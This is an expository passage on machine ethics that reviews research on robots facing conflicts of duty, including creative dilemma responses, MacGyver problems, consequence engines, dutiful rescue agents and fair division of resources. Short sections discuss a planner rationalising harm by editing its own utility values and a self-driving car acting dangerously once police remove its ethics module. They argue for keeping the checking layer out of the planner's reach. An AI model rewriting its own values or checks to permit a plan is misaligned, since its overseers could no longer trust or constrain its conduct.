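A procedure from Lindner, Kuhnert and colleagues, in *Perception of Creative Responses to Moral Dilemmas by a Conversational Robot*, includes this step explicitly. They describe each option in a dilemma as a "moral situation", which consists of a planning task, a plan and a utility function u that gives actions and facts a positive, negative or zero value. The robot then goes through these steps:

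1. It chooses an ethical principle and uses it to judge each plan in the dilemma.
2. If the principle permits one of the plans, the robot says that it will carry out that plan because it is permissible.
3. If the principle permits none of them, the robot can respond fatalistically, by saying that any of the plans will do since all are forbidden, or it can respond creatively.
4. To respond creatively, it constructs a new moral situation, which was not part of the dilemma and contains a plan that the principle permits.

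The robot can construct the new situation by postponing an event, adding a variable, changing the utilities or adding an action.

The Lying Dilemma is an example. A household robot has to get Mr Smith, a sick elderly man who is very hard to motivate, to exercise more. The robot considers telling him, falsely, that its employer will fire it if it fails. The model has two variables, *motivated* and *healthy*, which both start out false. The action *lie* has no preconditions and makes Mr Smith motivated. The event *improve* then makes him healthy if he is motivated. Lying has a value of −1, Mr Smith being healthy 3, and his being unhealthy −3. Whether he is motivated has no value in itself.

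Lindner and colleagues define three principles the robot could use. The deontological principle permits a plan if none of its actions has a negative value. The utilitarian principle permits a plan if no reachable state is better than the one it ends in. The third, based on Isaac Asimov's science fiction, forbids a plan that ends with a bad fact if another plan would have avoided it. For the creative response, they add an action called *remind*, in which the robot reminds Mr Smith how great life is with his grandchildren. Reminding him has a value of 0 and, like the lie, motivates him.

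| Plan | Value of the action | Value of his health | Deontological | Utilitarian | Asimovian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | −1 | 3 | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Do nothing | none | −3 | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| Remind | 0 | 3 | permitted | permitted | permitted |

Reminding Mr Smith is a joint solution, since he gets healthy and the robot doesn't lie. However, the procedure as stated would never reach it, because each of the three principles already permits one of the two original plans. The robot would stop at step 2 and either lie or do nothing. It would look for another plan only if it had to satisfy two principles together, such as the deontological and the utilitarian. Lying fails the deontological principle, doing nothing fails the utilitarian one, and only the reminder passes both. This suggests that a robot with two duties should start searching when no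 plan fulfils both of them, rather than when no plan satisfies the single principle it follows.

The Asimovian principle does trigger a search in their Coal Dilemma, a version of the trolley problem. A runaway train will kill four miners unless the robot diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Each option leads to a death that the other would avoid, so the principle forbids both. The care robot's conflict has the same structure. If the robot serves Ana, Ben misses a session he would otherwise have had, and vice versa.

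### Four kinds of change

Adding an action is the safest of the four changes, provided the agent can take the action and it has the effects the model assigns to it. *Remind* works in the Lying Dilemma because the modellers stipulated that it motivates Mr Smith, even though the story describes him as very hard to motivate. A real robot would have to try the reminder to find out whether it works. If it failed, the robot would still have its original two options and would have lost little.

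Postponing an event is different because an agent can change the event's time in its model without being able to affect the event itself. Lindner and colleagues give the example of slowing the trolley to allow time for a rescue. The agent can carry out this plan only if it has a brake or some other way to slow the trolley. Their example of adding a variable is introducing health insurance for everyone in the Heinz case, which might prevent similar cases in future but would not help Heinz's wife now.

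They include such answers deliberately because they see a moral dilemma as a tragedy that points to a failure of society or circumstances. A robot discussing a dilemma can usefully say what should change, but one that has to act by the end of its shift needs to separate such answers from plans.

Changing the utilities is the most suspicious of the four. Lindner and colleagues describe it as "explaining that some bad consequence is actually not as bad". Suppose the household robot changes the value of lying from −1 to 0. The deontological principle now permits the lie, although Mr Smith hears the same falsehood. The care robot could also give Ben's missed session a value of 0 and conclude that serving only Ana harms nobody. A search that can edit u can always succeed by setting every value to zero. This is a mathematical version of relabelling the harm, which we would call rationalisation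 in a person.

Values can also change for good reasons. If Ben tells the robot that he did his exercises this morning and doesn't want to repeat them, missing the session matters less. This change is justified because the robot has learned something about Ben. A sensible rule would be to let the robot lower a value only on evidence it would also have accepted without a conflict, and never because the lower value makes a plan permissible.

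The procedure also depends on people for the creative part. Lindner and colleagues say they had to model both the original situations and the creative ones by hand, and they name automatic generation as a challenge for future work. A person had to come up with the idea of reminding Mr Smith of his grandchildren before the program could check that it was permissible.

### Which answer people liked

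Lindner and colleagues also tested how people react to a robot that gives creative answers. They recruited 200 participants through the research platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to the Coal Dilemma, the Lying Dilemma or the Child Dilemma. In the Child Dilemma, a robot is looking after a ten-year-old who wants to watch a film rated unsuitable for under-twelves. All the other children have seen the film, but the parent has forbidden it.

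Each participant read about one dilemma and watched four short videos in which a robot called Immanuel gave a fatalistic, a utilitarian, a deontological and a creative answer. The participants then chose the solution they preferred, with these results:

| Preferred answer | Coal (64 people) | Lying (73 people) | Child (63 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatalistic | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 12 | 4 | 11 |
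| Deontological | 4 | 9 | 31 |
| Creative | 39 | 57 | 19 |

Most respondents preferred the creative answer in the Coal Dilemma (60.9%) and the Lying Dilemma (78.1%). In the Child Dilemma, 49.2% preferred the deontological answer, obeying the parent, and 30.2% preferred the creative one.

The researchers also asked participants which version of the robot was most appealing, and all three groups chose the creative version most often (60.9% for Coal, 74.0% for Lying and 42.9% for Child). Most participants (87.5%) thought the four versions had different personalities, and between 71% and 80% of each group identified the creative version as the creative one. Participants' scores on a questionnaire about their own creativity did not predict which answer they chose.

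In these results, most participants apparently weren't irritated by creative responses, which answers the worry that people might find them evasive. Someone who asks a robot what to do about a runaway train could reasonably be irritated if it changed the question.

The results don't show that the creative solutions would work or that trying them would be right. Unsurprisingly, people prefer a robot's proposal to save all five miners over killing one or four. The participants also judged a robot that was only talking about a dilemma, so none of them experienced the consequences of a failed plan. And each dilemma had only one creative answer, so participants may have liked those three particular ideas rather than creativity in general.

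The result for the Child Dilemma is perhaps the most useful to a robot designer. In earlier work by the same group, people were very uncertain about the Coal and Lying Dilemmas, but in the Child Dilemma they strongly preferred obeying the parent. Lindner and colleagues suggest that creative answers appeal most when people have no clear preference among the ordinary ones. If so, people may see no need for a robot to look for a clever way around a parent's instruction.

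### MacGyver problems

In *MacGyver Problems*, Sarathy and Scheutz (2018) study what an agent must do when nobody adds the missing action for it. They named these problems after the hero of a 1980s television series, a secret agent who escapes danger with paper clips, rubber bands and whatever else is at hand.

They distinguish between an agent's *world*, which is everything it could perceive or do with its sensors and limbs, and its *subdomain*, which is the part of that world it is currently aware of. Let R(world) be the set of states the agent could reach from its start state using everything in its world, and R(subdomain) the set it could reach using only what it is aware of. In slightly simplified form, a MacGyver problem is one where the goal holds in some state of R(world) but in no state of R(subdomain). Ordinary planning within the subdomain will therefore fail, even though the agent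 could reach the goal.

The care robot can't tell whether it has a MacGyver problem, with a free charger around the corner, or an impossible task, with no charger and no other way out. Sarathy and Scheutz prove that recognising a MacGyver problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Their proof that recognition is possible at all (for finite worlds) relies on a brute-force search of the agent's whole world. A robot can't carry out that search, because it has no description of the parts of its world that it is unaware of.

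Kasenberg and colleagues suggested formalising quasi-dilemmas as a subclass of MacGyver problems, but the fit isn't exact. A quasi-dilemma may have no solution, whereas a MacGyver problem always has one. A quasi-dilemma's solution may also lie within the agent's existing model, among plans that the agent hasn't had time to check. The overlap consists of the quasi-dilemmas that the agent can solve only by learning something new.

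To solve a MacGyver problem, the agent has to extend its subdomain until it can reach the goal by ordinary planning. It might do this by observing its surroundings, taking advice or examining its own abilities. In one of Sarathy and Scheutz's examples, a robot has to move a block without touching it, but it only knows how to move things by grasping them. There is a towel nearby. If the robot learns that it can push things as well as lift them, and that a towel can cover a block, it can cover the block and push both along together.

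Another example is tightening a screw when the screwdriver is missing. The robot's model contains an action for grabbing a *fastener* with a tool. If the robot relaxes this to grabbing any *object* with a tool, it can hold a coin in a pair of pliers and turn the screw with that, even if the screw sits in a deep recess. A program can apply this method systematically by going through its actions and checking what would happen if each part were something else. If the care robot replaces "the robot" with "somebody" in the action "the robot leads Ben's exercises", a nurse or volunteer could lead them instead.

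An agent can also miss options because its actions are too large. The robot in Sarathy and Scheutz's Cup World normally picks up and places objects in a single action that combines steps such as reaching, grasping and lifting, because planning is faster with fewer actions. When it has to move a block that its gripper may not touch, it might need those steps separately. The care robot's designers made a similar choice when they wrote Ana's session as one 50-minute block, so a planner that searches over such blocks can't find the compromise in which she gets 40 minutes.

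Sarathy and Scheutz think that no single rule of thumb will work for every MacGyver problem, and probably not even for every part of one problem, so an agent needs a collection of them. They relate this to psychological research on insight, which holds that people get stuck because they have represented a problem badly, and get unstuck by changing the representation. Other psychologists describe insight as remembering a similar problem. For a robot, remembering might take less computation than changing the representation. If it once ran short of battery and recharged in the middle of a shift, it could try that first when it faces a similar problem.

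### Robots that extend their own models

In a survey written with Gizzi, Nair, Chernova and Sinapov describe creative problem solving as a sub-area of AI concerned with abnormal problems that autonomous systems run into. Recent systems in this area often get their new ideas from language models. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, built a household robot planner called HUME that comes quite close to what a MacGyver problem requires. It works in a loop:

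1. A language model compares the goal with the robot's current model and proposes hypotheses about what is missing, such as where an object is, what properties it has or what an action does.
2. The system marks each hypothesis as unknown and adds an action for checking it.
3. A classical planner makes a plan on the optimistic assumption that the checks will succeed. Acting on an unchecked hypothesis carries a high cost, so the planner tends to schedule the checks early.
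4. The robot carries out the plan. If a check fails, the language model proposes something else and the robot plans again.

In one test, the robot had to bring a zero-sugar drink to a table. It guessed that there was one in the fridge, but the drink it picked up there wasn't sugar-free. It then tried the kitchen island and found the right one. In another test, a robot operating a microwave guessed that each press of a button would add 10 seconds. When the time rose by only 5, it corrected its model and set the timer to the required 40 seconds.

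In simulations by Xiao and colleagues, planners that couldn't extend their models consistently failed. Planners that treated their hypotheses as uncertain did better than planners that treated every hypothesis as a fact. These results are good evidence that a robot should check its ideas before relying on them. They are weaker evidence of how reliable the robot would be in a real home, because in the physical tests the researchers repeated failed movements until they worked and reset the scene by hand after problems such as dropped objects.

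The care robot could use the same method for its charger. It could hypothesize that there is a charger in the corridor and, if there is one, that nobody needs it. It could check both hypotheses on its way to Ana's room.

However, HUME might never propose the charger. Xiao and colleagues assume that the instruction itself mentions the missing objects and properties, as "bring a zero-sugar drink" does. "Give Ana and Ben their sessions" mentions neither batteries nor chargers. The robot would first have to work out that its battery is too low and set a goal of getting 20 more minutes. Xiao and colleagues plan for future versions to learn from failures what is missing from their models, which would probably help.

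HUME also assumes that every task is achievable. To stop the language model from giving up too early, its designers prevent it from declaring a task impossible and limit the number of attempts instead. They note that proving a task impossible in an open world is generally intractable. A robot in a quasi-dilemma can't make the same assumption, since someone may need a decision from it even when no solution exists. *SkillWrapper* (2025) describes a test with 50 problems in a simulated kitchen, including 10 that the robot can't accomplish, for which a planner gets credit if it returns an empty plan. But the kitchen has only six objects and the robot has five skills, so the test shows at most whether a planner can recognise an impossible task in a small, closed setting.

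Other work tests whether machines can find unusual physical solutions. In *MacGyver*, Tian, Ravichander and colleagues gave people and language models more than 1,600 written problems that call for unusual uses of objects. The problems were challenging for both, in different ways. In *RoboWits*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved such problems into a physics simulator, where a two-armed robot works at a table. The robot is given only the goal. To pick up a bank card lying flat, for instance, it has to work out that it can first push the card to the edge of the table.

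Lin and colleagues used AI agents to expand 30 tasks into 200 by changing the scenes. Some changes block the original solution but leave another one available. Others add a trap, such as a board that looks like a rigid lever but is soft. A robot controller built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without extra training for the tasks, succeeded about three times as often as the best model the researchers had trained on demonstrations. Its success still dropped by about a fifth on the altered tasks, and some tasks were too hard for nearly every system. Robots are getting much better at improvising, but a robot that has found one way out of a conflict may not find another when a small detail changes.

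HUME and *RoboWits* both count a task as a success when the robot reaches the goal, even if it broke a promise or took something that somebody else needed along the way. A robot that passed every test in *RoboWits* might be more likely to notice that the wheelchair's charger fits its own socket, and using the charger would count as a success even if the wheelchair's user needed it.

### Separate control for a creative machine

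Some computational logicians, who build programs that reason in formal logic, think that creativity makes a separate layer of ethical control necessary. They make the case for self-driving cars:

1. An intelligent car has to be able to improvise, because it will meet situations that nobody planned for.
2. If it improvises, its designers can't foresee exactly what it will do.
3. A car is also powerful, in the sense that its actions can do a great deal of good or harm.
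4. The designers therefore need a guarantee that covers plans they haven't thought of.
5. Testing can't provide this guarantee, because a car can pass any number of tests and still fail in new conditions. A proof in formal logic can.

One of their examples of improvisation is a driver on a steep, icy hill who can neither go back up nor brake normally. He gets down safely by steering into the snowbank at the kerb every fifteen feet or so to stop the car, although kerbs aren't designed as brakes. An improvising car may also need to break ordinary traffic rules, for example by crossing a double line to avoid a crash, so a list of those rules won't be enough to control it, and the control has to be based on the car's duties to people.

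They also think that this control should be part of the car's operating system, so that it is hard to remove. In their scenario, a police force removes the module that forbids combining high speed with reckless lane changes, in order to use the car for chases. The car then finds an elaborate plan that achieves something very valuable by driving that way, and without the module it can carry out the plan.

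The first four steps seem largely right, and they also apply to the care robot. The fifth is an overstatement of what logic can guarantee. A proof can guarantee that a plan satisfies certain formulas according to a certain model, but this doesn't help if the formulas leave out something important, as HAL's did. And if the model wrongly lists the charger as free, the robot will take someone else's charger even though the proof is valid.

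There is still a case for separating the part of the robot that proposes plans from the part that checks them against the duties. The first part can generate plans by any method its designers like, including a language model or random words, but it cannot edit the duties. The planner may therefore add "recharge" to its actions whenever it has evidence that a charger exists, but it may not set the value of Ben's session to zero.

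## Meeting both duties one after the other

Once "recharge" is among its actions, the care robot can keep both promises at different times. In many conflicts of duty, the agent can't do both things now, but neither is due now. To resolve such a conflict, an agent has to treat its duties as tasks with lengths and deadlines and look for an order in which it can finish them all on time.

### Durations and deadlines

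With the charger that adds one minute of battery per minute, the care robot needs

50 (Ana) + 20 (charging) + 30 (Ben) = 100 minutes

This fits the 120-minute shift with 20 minutes to spare, but it wouldn't fit a limit of 90. Changing the order wouldn't help, because the total is 100 minutes either way, but a faster charger would. If the charger adds r minutes of battery per minute, the schedule takes 80 + 20/r minutes, which is 90 when r = 2. With a slow charger, where r = ½, it takes the full 120.

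The robot has to check any individual deadlines as well as the total time. If Ana goes first, she finishes at minute 50 and Ben at minute 100. If Ben goes first, he finishes at minute 30 and Ana at minute 100. So if Ben expects a visitor at minute 60, the robot should start with him. But if Ana also has to finish by minute 90, neither order works, even though the 100 minutes fit within the shift.

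Deadlines also determine whether the robot can do something else on the way. Suppose Ana has to finish by minute 60. The robot can take a detour before her session only if

time now + length of detour + 50 ≤ 60

At the start of the shift, this allows a detour of up to 10 minutes. The robot could first spend 5 minutes helping Ben find his glasses, but not 20 minutes charging. It has to do the same calculation for its battery, which must still hold 50 minutes of charge after the detour.

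A schedule like this is a joint solution only if the promises leave the timing open. If the robot told Ben it would come at two o'clock, it would need his agreement to change the promise and come at three.

Whoever goes second also bears most of the risk. If the charger fails after Ana's session, the robot has only 10 minutes of battery left for Ben. Charging before either session would be safer, if the battery can hold 80 minutes and no deadline rules it out. The schedule still takes 100 minutes, but the robot finds out whether the charger works while it can still serve at least one person in full.

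### Winfield's two-human experiment

An early experiment shows what can go wrong when a robot has two people to help and no schedule. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested a small wheeled robot called A, which had to cross an arena containing a virtual hole, 60 cm square. A second robot, H, stood in for a human. H could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole, and drove straight towards it. A could save H by driving into its path, because H would then swerve to avoid a collision.

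A chose its moves with a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts what each possible next move would lead to. Every half second, the engine went through roughly these steps:

1. It took the current position and heading of each robot.
2. It simulated about 30 possible moves by A, looking 10 seconds ahead and assuming that H would keep going straight.
3. It scored the danger to each robot. In the researchers' illustration, 0 means safe, 4 a slow collision and 10 a fall into the hole.
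4. If H was equally safe whatever A did, A chose a move that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the move that was least dangerous for H.

In the illustration, standing still scores 0 for the robot and 10 for the human, while a collision scores 4 for both. The robot therefore risks the collision.

With one H to protect, A succeeded every time. The researchers then added a second proxy human, H2, and placed both at the same distance from the hole. The results over 33 runs were:

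| Proxy humans saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

In a blog post about the experiment, Winfield wrote that A clearly had time to save one of them in the runs where it saved neither. The videos showed A starting towards one, turning almost immediately towards the other, and reaching neither in time. A's engine kept no memory from one calculation to the next, so when it recalculated half a second later, it did not take into account that A had already set off to save H.

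Even one change of direction can make a robot fail in both duties. Suppose two people on opposite sides of a robot will fall in 10 seconds, and the robot needs 7 seconds to reach either. If it drives towards one for 2 seconds and then turns round, it needs 2 seconds to get back to where it started and 7 more to reach the other person. That makes 11 seconds, so both fall.

A's predictions were always slightly wrong because H didn't drive in a perfectly straight line, and constant recalculation corrected the error as A got closer. But a robot can update its predictions every half second without choosing whom to save each time. It could switch only when the other rescue had become better even after accounting for the need to turn round.

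In the three best runs, A saved the first robot quickly and had just enough time to reach the second. So in those runs at least, A could meet both duties by saving one robot and then the other. It did so by luck, because of small differences in where and when the robots started. Its engine evaluated one move at a time, so it never considered the option "save H, then H2".

Winfield and colleagues deliberately gave A no rule for choosing between the two proxy humans, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethics rather than engineering. This is a good reason not to program a robot to prefer, say, children to adults, but it doesn't justify letting the robot keep switching. If A had tossed a coin, which favours nobody, and stuck with the result, it would probably have saved one proxy human in most of the 14 runs where it saved neither.

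### What later versions changed

The indecision persisted when the Bristol group moved from wheeled robots to NAO humanoids. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that the NAO version sampled only some of the possible actions, whereas the earlier version had scored a whole grid of them. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) reported that the NAO robot appeared to change its mind in three of five trials with two proxy humans. He called the robot "pathologically indecisive" and attributed this partly to the engine continuously re-evaluating, about once a second.

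In some of the NAO experiments, the robot could also call out "danger!" If the proxy human answered that it had understood, the robot reclassified it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and didn't intervene. A warning could help a robot with two people to save, because if one of them heeds it, the robot can go to the other. Shouting takes almost no time and doesn't commit the robot to either rescue.

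In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the engine so that they could prove properties of it. They put a robot and two humans on a 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the centre. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The new engine first kept the actions that were best for the humans, and then, among those, the ones best for the robot.

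Using a model checker, a program that goes through every possible run of a system, the researchers confirmed that if the robot believed a human was in danger and had a safe path to that human, the human never fell in. The first human never fell in, but the second did with a probability of 0.71875.

The problem came from the robot's first move, not from the order of priority, which ranked humans above robots but didn't rank one human above the other. The robot always went to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal, and this put the hole between it and the second human. The robot then had no safe path, so the proof didn't cover the case. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their engine simulates only one action, so it can't predict when an apparently harmless action will leave the robot with only bad ones.

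In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues later put the ethical reasoning in a separate layer on top of the robot's ordinary controller. This should make the reasoning easier to inspect, but to save two people in turn, a robot also needs options that contain two rescues. In a use case from *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), a planner module suggests points where the robot could intercept a person heading for danger, and the robot evaluates each one. If the module suggested ordered pairs of these points, the robot could check whether either order would save both people.

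### An agent that checks before it takes a detour

An agent can stay committed to one task and still take on another when there is time. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) built such an agent for a simulated search-and-rescue mission. A user assigns it one victim to rescue, and it may come across others on the way. It can carry two people at once. It has to reach each victim before that victim's deadline and then deliver them to a safe haven. A norm forbids it from entering hazard zones.

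In the researchers' example, the user assigns the agent to rescue John. Another victim, Sheila, is close enough for a detour, but if the agent goes to her first, it will miss John's deadline. The "dutiful" agent therefore leaves Sheila and goes to John. Once John is on board, the agent can pick up a third victim, Max, without putting John at risk.

The agent revises its plan while carrying it out, as follows:

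1. It considers an extra rescue only if its next action is a movement, it has room on board, and it hasn't already made an extra rescue on this mission.
2. It looks for a waiting victim within five cells, other than the one the user assigned.
3. It checks that the norms permit the rescue. In this domain, the victim must not be in a hazard zone.
4. It checks that it could still reach the assigned victim in time after the detour.
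5. It predicts the state it would be in after picking up the extra victim, and checks that this state has higher utility than the current one.
6. If the rescue passes every check, the agent puts it at the front of its task list and rebuilds the rest of the list to follow it. Otherwise it carries on as before.

With s for the current state, s′ for the predicted one and v′ for the extra victim, the three main conditions are

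Allowed(s, v′) ∧ CanStillSucceed(s, v′) ∧ U(s′) > U(s)

The utility U gives 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board. It subtracts 100 for each death and smaller amounts for time and exposure to hazards.

U alone does not protect John, even though his death would cost 100 points, because s′ is the state immediately after the agent picks up Sheila. At that point John may still be alive, but with too little time left for the agent to reach him. An agent that relied on U alone would gain 50 points for Sheila and then lose John, for much the same reason that Dennis and colleagues' robot drove into the far corner. The separate check on the assigned task covers a longer period.

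Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared five agents on the same 1,000 random scenarios. Each had five victims and five hazard zones on a 20 × 20 grid, and a deadline of 45 time units for each victim. In one condition, entering a hazard cell broke the norm but took no extra time. The agents completed these shares of their assigned rescues:

| Agent | Makes extra rescues | Obeys the hazard norm | Protects the assigned task | Assigned rescues completed |
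|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | no | no | no | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | no | 0.633 |
| Deontic | no | yes | no | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | yes | yes | no | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | yes | yes | yes | 0.811 |

The dutiful agent completed its assigned rescue as often as the deontic agent, which never stopped for anyone else. Although it turned down some extra rescues, the dutiful agent saved more people overall than the utilitarian-deontic agent, with an average of 1.540 against 1.361.

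The comparison may overstate the effect of the check. The dutiful agent could make only one extra rescue per mission, and the rule for the utilitarian-deontic agent contains no such limit. Since the vehicle holds two people, the limit keeps a place free for the assigned victim. That free place could account for some of the improvement from 0.507 to 0.811, and testing the utilitarian-deontic agent with the same limit would show how much.

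The amoral agent got a perfect score because it could always reach its assigned victim by driving through the hazards, while the agents that obeyed the hazard norm failed in about 19% of scenarios. In a second condition, where each hazard cell took five extra time units to cross, the amoral agent's score dropped to 0.726 and the dutiful agent's stayed at 0.812. Obeying the norm then helped with the assigned rescue, because driving through hazards slowed the agent down. When the norm and the assigned rescue conflict, the dutiful agent puts the norm first and has no method for finding an action that satisfies both.

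The results also come from a simple grid world, where the agent can work out how long a detour will take, whereas a robot in a care home may have to wait for a lift. The researchers wrote the rules for revising the plan by hand, in terms of victims, movement and hazard zones, so another domain would need its own rules. A care robot would also need a broader check. The dutiful agent protects only the task its user assigned and treats any other rescue as optional, but the care robot has promised sessions to both Ana and Ben, so it should reject a detour that makes either session impossible.

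### Planning for several norms at once

The dutiful agent starts with one task and considers additions along the way. A planner can instead compare complete schedules before the agent acts. In *Implementation of Normative Practical Reasoning with Durative Actions*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues built such a planner with answer set programming, where a programmer writes logical rules that define a solution and a solver finds everything that satisfies them.

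Each action in their model has a duration as well as preconditions and effects. Each norm has five parts: its type (requirement or prohibition), the action that triggers it, the action it requires or forbids, a deadline, and a penalty for breaking it. The care robot's promise to Ben might be written as "after promising, start Ben's session within 40 minutes, or lose 30 points".

The agent fulfils such a duty if it *starts* the action before the deadline. If the session must end by a certain time, the deadline has to allow for its length. For example, Ben's 30-minute session must start by minute 90 to end within a 120-minute shift.

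Shams and colleagues define a conflict between two duties relative to a particular plan. Roughly, the duties conflict if the actions they require can't overlap and one action occupies the whole period in which the agent could have started the other. Suppose Ben's session has to start within 40 minutes and Ana's within 60. If the robot serves Ana first, her session fills minutes 0 to 50, including the whole 40 minutes in which Ben's could have started, so the duties conflict. If it serves Ben first and then charges for 20 minutes, it can start Ana's session at minute 50, before her deadline, so the duties don't conflict in that plan.

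The planner gives each plan a utility:

U(plan) = total value of the goals achieved − total penalties for the norms broken

If a robot loses 50 points for missing Ana's session and 30 for missing Ben's, and it can't recharge, it does best to serve Ana and lose 30. Recharging lets it serve both and lose nothing. A plan that fulfills both duties scores highest if one is available and no other goal competes with it, so the planner needs no special rule to look for one.

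Shams and colleagues' own example is about an employee with three goals. She wants a certificate, for which she has to pay a fee and take a test. She wants to submit some marking, which she has to do in the office. She also wants to go on strike, which rules out going to the office or attending company meetings. She can pay the fee with company funds, but must then attend a company meeting almost immediately or lose 4 points. The researchers tried two sets of values for her goals:

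| Plan | First set of values | Second set of values |
|---|---|---|
| Get the certificate and strike, but miss the meeting | 8 + 9 − 4 = 13 | 5 + 7 − 4 = 8 |
| Get the certificate, do the marking and attend the meeting | 8 + 3 = 11 | 5 + 7 = 12 |

With the first set, the employee does best to break the norm, because the strike is worth more to her than the marking and the penalty together. But the model lets her pay the fee only with company funds. If she could pay it herself, she could take the test and strike without breaking any norm, and would get 17 points minus whatever the fee was worth to her. The planner compared every plan its model allows, but the model leaves out this obvious third option.

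The best plan for the second set of values is odd in a different way, because the employee takes her test during the company meeting. The planner lets two actions overlap unless their preconditions or effects contradict each other, and the model doesn't include the fact that she can't be in two places at once. This does no harm here, since she could take the test after the meeting for the same score. A care robot with the same gap in its model might plan to serve Ana and Ben at the same time in different rooms. To prevent this, its designers could add preconditions requiring the robot to be in Ana's room for her session and outside it for Ben's.

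In Shams and colleagues' model, an agent follows its chosen plan to the end, and they leave revising plans to future work. Winfield's robot, by contrast, reconsidered its choice every half second. The care robot needs something in between, and it can use the spare time in its schedule to decide when to reconsider. Suppose it finishes with Ana at minute 50 and finds somebody else using the charger. It still needs 20 minutes to charge and 30 for Ben, so it can wait until minute 70 without changing its plan. If the charger is still busy then, the robot can no longer charge there and give Ben his full session before the shift ends, so it has to work out how much of the session he can still get.

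## Dividing a resource between two claims

If the charger never comes free, the robot can't keep both promises in full, whatever order it holds the sessions in, because it has 60 minutes of battery and owes 80 minutes of sessions. It can still give Ana and Ben some time each by shortening the sessions, but it has to decide how much time each of them loses.

Let E be the amount available, and let a and b be the amounts the robot promised Ana and Ben. If E ≥ a + b, the robot can keep both promises in full, which is a joint solution and needs no rule for dividing. If E is smaller, a split is at best a compromise, and it may fail both people if the parts are too small to be useful.

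### Three ways to divide 60 minutes

The most familiar rule is proportional division, which gives everyone the same fraction of what they are owed. The robot has 60 of the 80 minutes it needs, or three quarters, so Ana gets 37.5 minutes and Ben gets 22.5. Each promised minute counts the same, whether it was promised to Ana or Ben. Modern law often divides a bankrupt estate this way. *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (Aumann and Maschler, 1985) gives the reasoning that each dollar of debt should count the same, whoever the creditor is.

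The equal awards rule gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they are owed. Half of the 60 minutes is 30, which is what the robot promised Ben, so it keeps that promise in full. Ana gets 30 of the 50 minutes it promised her. The medieval scholar Maimonides adopted this rule for bankruptcies.

A third rule comes from a case in the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law. Two people are holding a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half, and the ruling awards them three quarters and one quarter. The person who claims half concedes the other half, so they are only arguing about one half, and they split that equally. The same reasoning works for the battery:

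1. Ana claims 50 of the 60 minutes, so she concedes 10 to Ben.
2. Ben claims 30 of the 60, so he concedes 30 to Ana.
3. That leaves 60 − 10 − 30 = 20 minutes that both of them claim.
4. Each gets half of the contested part, which is 10 minutes.
5. Ana therefore gets 30 + 10 = 40 minutes, and Ben gets 10 + 10 = 20.

In Aumann and Maschler's formula, Ana's share is

½[E − (E − a)₊ − (E − b)₊] + (E − b)₊

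where z₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so nobody can concede a negative amount. The bracket contains the contested part, and the last term is what Ben concedes.

With 60 minutes, the contested-garment rule makes Ana and Ben lose 10 minutes each. It doesn't always divide the loss equally, as the results for other battery levels show:

| Battery | Proportional (Ana, Ben) | Equal awards (Ana, Ben) | Contested garment (Ana, Ben) |
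|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5, 7.5 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| 40 | 25, 15 | 20, 20 | 25, 15 |
| 60 | 37.5, 22.5 | 30, 30 | 40, 20 |
| 70 | 43.75, 26.25 | 40, 30 | 45, 25 |

The contested-garment rule gives equal awards when the battery is very low and equal losses when there is nearly enough for both. Aumann and Maschler justify the switch by presuming that someone who gets more than half of what she is owed thinks about what she lost, while someone who gets less than half has written off the debt and is glad of whatever she receives. They add that it is unjust for one creditor to get most of his claim while another loses most of hers. The equal awards rule does this with 40 minutes of battery, giving Ben two thirds of his session and Ana two fifths of hers. Aumann and Maschler find their psychological presumption in Talmudic law and did not measure it, and Ana may be just as annoyed at 24 minutes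 as at 26.

Aumann and Maschler were trying to explain a different passage, about a man who dies owing three creditors 100, 200 and 300. If he leaves 100, each creditor gets 33⅓, which looks like equal division. If he leaves 300, they get 50, 100 and 150, which looks proportional. But if he leaves 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, which fits neither pattern. Commentators have struggled with these numbers for about two thousand years, and one modern scholar suspected copying errors.

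The puzzling division arises because any two of the creditors split their combined share by the contested-garment rule. The creditors with claims of 100 and 200, for example, receive 125 between them. The one claiming 100 concedes 25 to the other, and they split the remaining 100 equally, which gives them 50 and 75. Aumann and Maschler proved that every bankruptcy problem has exactly one division with this property. A robot that owes sessions to three or more people could therefore use the same rule.

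An old objection to using the garment case for debts is that the two people holding the garment can't both be right about who owns it, whereas a bankrupt's creditors all have valid claims, as Ana and Ben do. Aumann and Maschler accept that this difference is important but don't see why it should rule out the method. The objection does seem to weaken one step, the equal split of the contested part. That split is a natural hedge if a judge can't tell who is right, but if both are right it needs some other defence, such as that Ana and Ben should bear the shortfall equally.

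The contested-garment rule has a practical advantage when a robot has promised one person more than the whole battery, because it ignores the excess. Suppose the robot had promised Ana 60 minutes. Proportional division would give her 40 minutes and Ben 20. If the robot had promised her 120, she would get 48 and Ben 12, so Ben would lose 8 minutes because of a promise the robot could never have kept. The contested-garment rule gives Ana 45 and Ben 15 in both cases.

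All three rules are defensible, but Ana does best under the contested-garment rule and Ben under equal awards. The robot's designers should choose a rule before a conflict arises, because a robot that chose one after working out the results could favour either claimant and still appear to be following a rule.

### When a short session does no good

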